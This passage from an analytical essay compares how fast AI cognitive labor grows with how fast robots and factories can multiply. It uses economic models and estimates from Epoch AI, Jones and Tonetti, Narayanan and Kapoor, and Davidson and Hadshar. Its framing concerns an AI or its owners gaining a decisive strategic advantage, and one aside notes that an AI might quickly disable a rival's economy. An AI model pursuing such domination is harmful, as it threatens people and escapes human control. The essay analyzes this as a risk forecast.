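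The factor of 10 for cheaper running is harder to defend because it is based on prices, which fall when chips get cheaper and when competing sellers accept lower profits, as well as when software improves. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level, so 10 is near the bottom of the range. But the calculation multiplies the fall in price by the growth in hardware, which counts cheaper chips twice. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Removing this gain lowers the 10 to 7.7 and the 25 to about 19.

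A more direct measure is the number of copies of a model that fit on a given set of chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that this number has grown more than 3 times a year over the past five years. Multiplying 3 by 2.5 for hardware growth gives 7.5 times a year. The hardware factor may be higher than 2.5, because Epoch AI's measure of the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Using 4.6 instead gives about 14 times a year.

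| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Capacity to run agents, hardware only | 4.6 times | 5.4 months |
| Compute and copies per chip | 7.5 times | 4.1 months |
| Capacity to run agents and copies per chip | 14 times | 3.2 months |
| Compute and price fall, corrected for cheaper chips | 19 times | 2.8 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 25 times | 2.6 months |
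| The same with gains after training | 75 times | 1.9 months |

The estimates range from 7.5 to 75 once software is included. The range from 7.5 to 25 seems the most defensible, because the factor of 3 for gains after training is informal and partly double-counts improvements already reflected in prices. Even at the lowest rate, cognitive labor doubles about 23 times as fast as the stock of industrial robots.

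All of this assumes that a task needs the same number of tokens every year, but newer systems use more because they reason at length before they answer, and agents read and write large amounts of text as they work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computation used by OpenAI researchers' coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has been doubling roughly every month. That pace cannot last, since a year of it would multiply usage by 4,096, but it shows how quickly usage can grow faster than costs fall. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand for tokens as growing much faster than supply.

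If computation per task grows 5 times a year, a 25-fold increase in capacity over that year allows only 5 times as many tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse would answer that longer reasoning is itself a use of cognitive labor, so longer tasks change the form of the growth but not its size. Developers can double the number of AI researchers or let each one think twice as long, and they will choose whichever is more productive.

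The answer is persuasive for customers who pay for the extra tokens, because they presumably get something worth the price. It is less persuasive for OpenAI's own staff, who don't pay the prices that Epoch AI uses to value their consumption. Using ten times as much computation on a problem also rarely gives an answer ten times as good. Cognitive labor has therefore probably grown more slowly when measured in useful results than when measured in tokens, but the size of the difference is unknown.

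The paper also leaves out the possible gain from smarter models. It counts only additional copies of a model of fixed ability, while developers have mostly chosen to build smarter ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, although brain size and education vary only modestly. If AI systems vary in the same way, a modest gain in ability could be worth more than a large increase in the number of copies.

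No one has a unit for measuring how these two effects balance. The human-researcher equivalent works for tasks that both people and AI systems can do, but it has no clear value for a system that writes software faster than any team and cannot run a laboratory experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

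Forethought's newsletter summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that even if improvements slowed to half their rate, AI could still overtake all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. Halving the rate of doubling means growth of 5 times a year instead of 25. At that rate, millionfold growth takes about eight and a half years, so the claim holds only if AI research effort reaches the human level within about a year and a half. The slower rates in the table are all at least 5 times a year once software is included.

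### What could slow compute

Electricity is one limit on the growth of compute. The 10-gigawatt figure for the world's AI chips in January 2026 covers only the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double the total. By July 2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power use of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

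If the trends of 2019 to 2025 continued, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Pilz and his co-authors think chip makers and investors could probably supply the chips and the money. They expect power to be the main constraint, because no existing industrial site uses that much. Companies could get around it by spreading a training run over several sites, but this would make the engineering more complicated.

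Memory also limits how many users a chip can serve, even when the chip has arithmetic capacity to spare. While a model works through a long document or task, it keeps a record of everything it has read so far in fast memory beside the chip, and the record grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that a compute shortage is probably near, especially for the long tasks that agents do. It forecasts that prices for the best models will rise, while everyday users move to smaller models that improve fast enough to match today's best. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly rent for chips had already risen by about 30 percent that year.

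Money may be the tightest limit on the growth of AI compute. The companies that build the largest data centers have raised their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. World spending on AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Three more years of 70 percent growth would take it to about $4.9 trillion, close to 5 percent of today's world output. According to Epoch AI, the five largest companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or raise capital to keep expanding at this pace.

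The leading AI developers can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they kept growing 4 times a year while total compute grew 3 times, a share of 20 percent would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry. To keep growing 4 times a year, capital spending would then have to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers possible only if AI has already greatly accelerated economic growth.

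MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a slowdown. They think the largest training runs can grow by another factor of 10,000 before power and other constraints prevent further growth, probably within a decade, and that algorithms will improve by another factor of 1,000. Combined, that is a factor of ten million over a decade, or 5 per year, which is half the recent rate. If hardware for running models still grew by a factor of 2.5 per year, AI research effort would grow by a factor of 12.5 per year instead of 25.

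Compute would keep growing for some time even if spending stopped rising. If AI companies spent the same amount every year from 2027, and chips continued to become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the amount of compute added would rise by 30 percent a year. The total stock would grow about 80 percent in 2027, 60 percent in 2028 and 50 percent in 2029, and its growth rate would then approach 30 percent a year. At that rate it would double every 2.6 years, growing about three times as fast as the robot stock did in 2025. A cut in spending, or an end to the improvement in chips, would bring the growth of compute closer to that of robots.

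## The view that slow growth of machines would delay an AI advantage by years or decades

If compute keeps growing much faster than the stock of robots, an AI that needed machines to dominate its rivals would have to wait for industry to build them. The best-developed arguments that the wait would be long are about the whole economy, and they apply only partly to a strategic advantage.

### Who expects a long wait

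Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they divide progress into the invention of new methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organizations. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention does not remove the limits on the other two. They write that for earlier technologies such as electricity, "diffusion occurs over decades, not years". In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep improving rapidly.

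Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, gives a reason for delay that would hold even if everyone adopted AI at once. Production takes many tasks, and doing some of them extremely well cannot make up for the slow ones, which Jones calls weak links. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) wrote that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", an idea he takes from the economist William Baumol. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which calculation to run.

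Other economists forecast small gains on narrower grounds. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that over the next decade AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. After ten years, the gain is under 1 percent on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 percent on theirs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, criticizes a Nobel laureate's forecast of about 1 percent, apparently Acemoglu's, because it in effect assumes that AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. If Binder is right, the forecast covers only the gains from existing tools and has little bearing on what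 much more capable systems could do.

Jones's argument needs one change before it applies to robots. In his work with Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, human labor is the scarce input and machines improve quickly. In the case of robots, machines are the scarce input and cognitive labor is plentiful. The mathematics is the same, but machines, unlike workers, can be manufactured.

### How little extra thinking adds when machines are scarce

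Suppose a country produces output *Y* from cognitive labor *C* and machines *M*. Economists often describe such cases with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

*Y* = [*a* × *C*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *M*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like pilots and single-seat aircraft. Below 1 they are complements, and even an unlimited supply of one gives only limited output, whereas at 1 or above it allows unlimited output.

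All three quantities start at 1, and *a* is the share of costs that goes to cognitive labor. A third is a reasonable value because about two thirds of American GDP goes to labor, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely at a computer. The other two thirds count as machines here, although they also include physical labor and buildings.

Now let cognitive labor rise a hundredfold while machines rise 9 percent. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the arithmetic is short:

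*Y* = 1 / (0.333/100 + 0.667/1.09) = 1 / (0.0033 + 0.6116) = 1.63

Output rises by 63 percent. Cognitive labor has become so abundant that its term in the sum is almost zero, and the rest of the sum depends only on machines.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the thinking and 9% more machines | Output with unlimited thinking and 9% more machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
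| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 42 |
| 1 | 4.9 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 11 | no limit |

At σ = 0.3, another hundredfold rise in cognitive labor would add less than a thousandth of a percent to output. The delay argument is most persuasive here, because from then on output can grow only as fast as the machines do, however many chips the country buys. If cognitive labor grows 7.5 to 25 times a year, as estimated, a hundredfold rise takes about a year and a half to a little over two years. Machines would grow 13 to 22 percent in that time, which changes the table only slightly.

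The ceiling rises quickly as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.7, a hundredfold increase in thinking more than doubles output. At σ = 0.9, it nearly quadruples output, which could still grow another tenfold before reaching the ceiling. The delay argument therefore depends heavily on whether σ is closer to 0.3 or 0.9.

### What economists know about the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For the elasticity between capital and labor, they cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, who argue for a mean of 0.3, and recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures because capital can also take over tasks from labor, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

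They also cite the share of income that American businesses pay for computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of income on it as it became cheaper.

None of these estimates concerns AI cognitive labor and robots. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) comes closer by estimating the elasticity between researchers' work and computing power at AI companies. One version of its model gives 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. The other, which takes into account the size of experiments near the frontier, gives −0.10. A true elasticity cannot be negative, so this result amounts to zero, which means the two must be used in fixed proportions. Both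 versions are reasonable, and their results differ too much for the data to settle the question even for AI research.

Using one number for σ is also a simplification. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, makes the same simplification, though according to its documentation the real relationship between human and AI labor is probably much richer and will change over time. The same is likely true of thinking and machines. In the first weeks after AI systems take over a factory, they can do little more than schedule its existing equipment better. Within a few years they could redesign the products and the production line to need fewer machines, so σ is probably higher over years than over weeks.

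In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculate that automation would raise output enormously even if a tenth of tasks could not be cheaply automated, unless ρ were below about −2, which they consider perhaps implausibly low. A ρ of −2 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 1/3, slightly above Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. By their formula, if 90 percent of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would grow 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3 and 10-fold at σ = 0.5. The two pairs of economists use similar mathematics and disagree mainly over the value of this parameter, which nobody has measured for this case.

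### Scarce machines become more valuable

The worked example's weakest assumption is that the growth of machines is fixed at 9 percent. Under the same formula, after the hundredfold rise in thinking, an extra machine adds 1.8 times as much output as before at σ = 0.3, 2.2 times at 0.5 and 3.1 times at 0.7. An extra unit of thinking adds only about 1/3,800 as much as it did at the start, at σ = 0.5. Investors would therefore switch from buying chips to buying robots. Even a partial switch of the nearly $1 trillion a year now going into AI chips and data centers could be large compared with today's robot industry.

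Higher spending would not raise robot output immediately, because manufacturers first need factories, parts and suppliers. But if the weak-link argument is right, demand for machines will surge, and robot growth would stay at 9 percent only if something other than demand limited production.

Weak links also make an economy easier to damage, as Jones notes in his 2026 essay. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. In a CES model with σ = 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent, while losing 90 percent of existing software would cut output by half. Real businesses would find workarounds, so the true loss would be smaller, but it would still exceed the gain. Even if AI cannot quickly build a much larger economy, it might be able to quickly disable a rival's.

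### Testing, regulation, installation and customers

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how organizations behave. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as forecasting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods, largely because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. A tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add further checks, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

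The best example supporting this view for physical machines is the self-driving car. The AI system AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because a lost game does no harm. Driverless cars also improve through repeated practice and correction, but this has taken over two decades because developers could not put many cars on public roads until earlier versions were safe enough. Robots that work near people face the same limit. Mistakes by a robot inside a fenced factory do less harm, so the limit is probably less strict for industrial production than for taxis.

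Adopting a new technology also takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors, but gained a lot once they had rearranged whole factories around production lines, changed how managers ran them and retrained workers. Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten, so each firm may have to learn separately how to use AI.

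The comparison with electrification applies mainly to existing factories. A company that builds a new plant around robots doesn't have to rebuild an old one, although it has to wait for construction. Much of the cost of installing robots today also goes to mental work. Binder points out that industrial arms could neither see nor reason, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. If AI systems made this kind of work plentiful, installation would become cheaper.

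Customers may still decline to buy. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey that found 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In 2025 they reported that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose its reasoning models on any given day, nearly a year after their release. These figures are old for a fast-moving subject, and they describe people deciding whether to change their own habits. A factory owner who could save on wages by buying robots has a clearer incentive. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labor at $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. His calculation includes only the robot's price, but even at ten times that cost the robot would pay for itself in a little over a year, provided it could do the work.

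### Does slow adoption only postpone the growth?

Binder accepts that adoption takes time but denies that the delay matters much. He writes that nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of adoption are "a rounding error" compared with that uncertainty. He expects AI workers to spread more like an influx of skilled laborers than like cars or railways. He thinks regulation would slow the process without stopping it, because the build-out would move to whichever state or country allowed it, and countries that refused would fall behind.

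Anyone interested in strategic advantage needs to know how long the advantage takes to arrive after the AI does. The rounding-error reply doesn't address this, because uncertainty about when the AI will arrive doesn't shorten the wait. Adoption lags also differ between countries, and Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. On his own assumptions, a lag of a few years could therefore decide which country is ahead.

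His point about regulation is stronger. Rules on medical devices or public roads would not stop a government from building automated arms factories on its own land, and a government in a race has strong reason to exempt them. Customers' reluctance would not stop it either, since the government would be the customer. Safety testing is harder to escape, because even a government's factory produces nothing if it does not work. The adoption argument is therefore stronger for hospitals, offices and city streets than for the production that a strategic advantage would need.

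The lag may also shrink as AI improves. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, takes them to mean that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous one is widely used. It also mentions the opposing suggestion that a system with strong general skills could advance in new areas without much feedback from them. If so, firm-by-firm learning would be much quicker than it was for electricity.

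### If people must still do one task in twenty

Binder's main reply to the weak-link argument is that workers displaced by automation could move to the tasks that still need people. If people had to keep doing one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

Jones and Tonetti's model provides a check on this. Suppose people do every task in an economy, all tasks matter equally, and machines then take over 95 percent of them with unlimited capacity. If the displaced workers did nothing, output would be multiplied by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or 3.6 at σ = 0.3. If they all moved to the remaining 5 percent of tasks, each of those tasks would have twenty times as many workers, and output would rise another twentyfold, to 72 times its starting level. When tasks work only in fixed proportions (σ = 0), the total increase is exactly twentyfold, so Binder's number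 is the lowest the model allows.

The increase in output is smaller if machines already do much of the work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 81 percent of the tasks in American private business were automated by 2023. If "one task in twenty" means one in twenty of all tasks, the human share falls from 19 percent to 5 percent, and each remaining task gets about four times as many workers. Output then rises about 8.5-fold at σ = 0.3, or about fourfold with fixed proportions. Both versions assume that a former accountant can do whatever tasks are left, and that enough machines exist to do all the others. The second assumption is what is in dispute, so Binder's reply shows that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not stop an automated economy from growing, but not how soon that growth could start.

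Jones and Tonetti show that if some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5 percent a year. Automating the other tasks would then produce a one-time gain in output, which Erdil and Besiroglu call a level effect, rather than a lasting rise in the growth rate. This distinction matters a great deal for living standards in the next century but much less for strategic advantage, because a country that produced even eight times as much as before, while its rivals' output stayed the same, would not need further growth to dominate them.

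The tasks likely to be hardest to automate may not hold back an arms industry. Jones and Tonetti's examples are caring for a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. Only rewiring is clearly industrial work. Binder's automated economy needs construction, machining and assembly, but can grow without robot doctors or babysitters.

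### Today's trend and the possibilities after full automation

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth depends heavily on the pace of automation. When they assume that machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes anything real at that point, but it does predict the acceleration beforehand.

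*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor responding to Jones, cites 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fast scenario. Bayesian Investor considers this too low and expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

The simulations extrapolate from past rates of automation, which are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each decade, a method they call heroic. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but this falls to 0.1 points if the true automation rate is half the rate from ChatGPT. They mark the paper as preliminary.

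Other models support a shorter delay. Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia show in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) that, under their assumptions, an economy eventually automates every task even when tasks are complements, but this result describes the long-run limit and does not include a date. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

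In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in Binder's, growth becomes explosive once machines can do every task, so Jones and Binder disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict explosive growth. They try to predict a world with AI far more advanced than today's but not superintelligent, and think it futile to predict what follows. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves, although they think the external limits on using such systems would remain.

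The 9 percent growth of the robot stock reflects today's buyers and factories. It is good evidence that an AI needing millions of new machines could not get them in its first year, but poor evidence about the tenth year, because by then the AI's owners would have had a strong reason to expand production and the AI might have been doing the engineering. If machines are the limit, a twentyfold increase in output takes 35 years at 9 percent growth a year, 11 years at 30 percent, and a little over four years if the number of machines doubles annually.

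## The view that automated factories would close the gap within a few years

Some researchers expect the number of machines to double about every year once robots can build robots, which would remove most of the long wait for machines to catch up with AI. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case in a rough note for Forethought on the "industrial explosion". They expect physical growth to start later than growth in AI cognitive labor and to be slower at first, then to accelerate for as long as machines keep getting cheaper to make.

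### Why robots that build robots would change the growth rate

A factory that doubles its machinery but not its workers gets much less than twice the output, while doubling both roughly doubles output (constant returns to scale). As 80,000 Hours explains, today's economy can reinvest its output in more machinery but cannot manufacture more workers, so growth stays slow. A robot that could do any physical job would remove this limit. 80,000 Hours cites Erdil and Besiroglu's result that, in a standard growth model, a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 would raise economic growth to about 30 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles every 2.6 years.

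Davidson and Hadshar think this loop will start after AI systems have taken over much mental work, partly because mental work is easier for them to learn. Documents and meeting notes record how people do office work, while data on physical work are expensive to gather. Fields such as AI research also involve a narrower range of tasks than physical work, and tasks done entirely on a computer avoid real-world complications.

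They also expect the loop to be slower. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for algorithms. The range for robots includes the figure for chips, so it is weak evidence that robots improve more slowly than chips. Their stronger argument is that building a factory takes longer than copying a model.

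In Davidson and Hadshar's account, AI systems first raise output by directing human workers, then run fully automated factories, and eventually use machines built at the scale of atoms. The feedback loop begins with the automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar picture a large set of factories reproducing itself by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than any single robot copying itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid because most existing equipment is made for people, but less human-looking designs would probably be more efficient later.

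### How long manufacturing takes to produce its own value

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the stock of robots and other machines could double at the start, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI labor to control it. The estimate they trust more begins with American manufacturing in 2022. By their figures, the sector used physical capital worth 5.4 to produce value added of 2.6 in a year. Value added is what a business sells minus the materials and services it buys in. If the whole amount went into new factories and machines, then

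doubling time = value of capital / yearly value added = 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

The note's summary table inverts this fraction. Dividing 2.6 by 5.4 gives 0.48, which is the yearly growth rate (48 percent), not a number of years. The worked examples use the right formula, so a factory that cost $1 billion and produces $0.5 billion a year takes two years to produce its own value.

The note also gives both amounts in billions of dollars instead of trillions, which does not affect the result because both are too small by the same factor. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put manufacturing value added at $2,684.5 billion in 2022, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025). The bureau's capital figures are in *United States NIPA 2023*, a page from CEIC, a company that republishes official statistics. Makers of nondurable goods such as chemicals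 and food had $2,810 billion of fixed assets in 2022, and the eleven durable-goods industries had $2,654 billion. Dividing the total of $5.46 trillion by the $2.68 trillion of value added gives 2.0 years.

The bureau's figure for capital includes non-physical assets. Dror Poleg, in *The Intangible Economy Must Keep Rebuilding Itself*, reports that intellectual property, such as software and research, made up 15.1 percent of the capital stock of American private business in 2024. Removing the same share from manufacturing capital would shorten the doubling time to 1.7 years. Manufacturing's share is probably higher, because the chemical industry, which includes drug makers, holds more than a quarter of the sector's assets. An automated economy would also need designs, but it would have to make each one only once.

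Factories also depend on other industries, such as mining and construction. In 2022, American mining used about $2.0 trillion of fixed assets to produce $0.46 trillion of value added, so it took 4.3 years to produce value added equal to its assets. Construction took only five months. Combining both with manufacturing gives 1.9 years, almost the same as for manufacturing alone. But construction looks so fast because people do most of the work, and they don't count as capital. In an automated economy, robots would replace them, and the economy would have to build those robots too.

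The same problem affects the manufacturing figure, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. They estimate that human labor makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. They expect robot labor to cost less, and think running factories day and night would more than offset its cost. Input-output models, which trace what each industry buys from the others, can count the replacement robots directly.

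Two smaller corrections roughly cancel out. A factory can reinvest each month's output without waiting two years, and continuous reinvestment at 49 percent a year would double the capital in ln 2 / 0.49 = 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out every year, the doubling time would lengthen to 1.8 years. So about two years is a fair estimate from the official figures if factories run as they do now.

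Davidson and Hadshar cut their estimated doubling time from two years to "1 year or less" by assuming that superhuman AI managers and operators would shorten it by a factor of two to four. They base this on the differences between average and excellent workers and firms today, estimating that AI could make individual workers about twice as productive and whole firms about three times as productive. They reduce the combined sixfold gain because building factories quickly is hard. The best firms may also owe some of their lead to better equipment or locations, which an AI manager could not give to every firm.

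### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

The other estimate imagines humanoid robots that can do every physical task as well as a person and cost what humanoids cost today. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot does three times as much because it works day and night, and twice as much again because AI systems direct it as well as the most productive workers direct themselves. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year. Makers spend somewhere between $30,000 and $150,000 on a humanoid, and the estimate uses $100,000, so

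payback time = $100,000 / $240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months

This result is sensitive to the assumptions. The range of robot costs alone would put it anywhere from six weeks to seven and a half months, and it would be ten months if robots were no better than the average worker. The calculation also values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. Lower wages wouldn't slow the loop by themselves, because they would also make robots cheaper to build.

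Davidson and Hadshar think a five-month doubling time is too short because today's price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. Owners might recover the cost of a factory over ten years. To double the number of robots in one year, the economy has to build a second set of factories in that year, which raises the charge per robot tenfold. A two-year doubling time raises it fivefold. Davidson and Hadshar consider two years feasible because a robot would earn six times as much in that time as in five months. The correct multiple is 4.8 (24 months divided by five), but their conclusion still holds because the factory is only part of a robot's cost.

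This can be worked out for any factory share. Let *s* be the share of the $100,000 that pays for the factory, and *T* the doubling time in years. Robots earn back their full cost when

240,000 × *T* = 100,000 × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × 10/*T*]

If the factory accounts for 10 percent of the cost, *T* is about ten months. It rises to 1.2 years at 25 percent, 1.6 years at 50 percent, and 2.0 years if the factory is the entire cost. Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to two years therefore holds for any factory share above about 16 percent.

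A new factory now takes one or two years to build. Doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar describe as a fiftyfold speedup. They expect this to be extremely expensive and probably impossible without better technology.

They then halve their range, to about one year or less, on the assumption that half of what a robot costs today pays for human mental work that AI would do almost for free. This step is weaker than the others. Free engineering would lower the cost of a factory, but builders would still have to pour the concrete and install the machines. If construction time limits the doubling, cheaper design would speed it up only where design was causing the delay. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the payback estimate than on the manufacturing one.

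### One year or a few years

The note gives inconsistent estimates of the first doubling time. The main text gives about a year, "rather than a month or a decade", and the summary table in the appendix also gives about one year for both methods. But the appendix ends with the conclusion that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years", right after a list of reasons to expect a shorter time in the real world. For example, people would still be helping to make robots, and owners of existing factories could switch them to robot production before anyone had to build new ones. 80,000 Hours thinks the world's car factories could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

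According to 80,000 Hours, researchers who doubt that AI could rapidly improve itself through better algorithms alone also expect a slower outcome, a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years driven by chips and robots. In Epoch AI's GATE model, which by default starts from an AI that can do a tenth of economically important tasks, world output doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after fifteen. GATE mainly models reinvestment in computer hardware, so it only loosely supports any figure about robots.

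### How falling costs would speed up the loop

If robot technology stood still, the stock of machines would grow at a constant rate, at least until resources ran short. If robots became twice as easy to make, the same factories would turn out twice as many and the growth rate would double. To judge how soon that might happen, Davidson and Hadshar use the experience curve, the regular fall in unit cost as cumulative production rises. They collected estimates from other industries because they found no trustworthy data for robots:

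| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (the investment firm ARK Invest, no raw data) | 1 |

The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and chips come from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, which measured research spending rather than units produced. Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. If AI increased research effort faster than that, costs could fall sooner. But robot research also needs experiments on real machines, so it may not speed up as much as research done entirely on computers.

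Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, the figure for the whole economy, each doubling would multiply the cost by 2 to the power −1/3, or 0.79, so the next would take 0.79 times as long. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take nine and a half months, the third seven and a half, and the fourth six.

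| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Thousandfold growth, first doubling 1 year | Thousandfold growth, first doubling 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.4 years | 13 years |
| 5 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| 10 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 22 years |
| Costs never fall | 1.00 | 10 years | 30 years |

The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as the learning rate. Compute now doubles about every nine months. If the first doubling of robots takes one year and costs halve every three doublings, robots would be doubling faster than compute in less than two years. If the first doubling takes three years, reaching that point would take eleven years. Of these two cases, only the first closes the gap in growth rates within a few years, and both periods begin when robots can do essentially all the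 physical work.

The calculation also assumes that everything in the loop gets cheaper together. Davidson and Hadshar call this a large uncertainty, because one kind of capital whose cost falls little as production grows could hold back the rest. If buildings, power lines and heavy machinery initially made up half the cost of an automated economy's capital and never got cheaper, the doubling time could never fall below half its starting length, even if robots became free.

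The cause of the savings is also uncertain. In many industries production has grown steadily, so it is hard to tell from the data how much costs fell because firms made more and how much because time passed and science advanced. If much of the fall came with time, squeezing decades of production into five years would save less than the experience curve predicts. Abundant AI researchers might make up some of the difference.

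### Why doubling times of days or weeks are speculative

Davidson and Hadshar think robot doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. This idea is based on biology and on extrapolating the experience curve. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and how natural resources might limit them.

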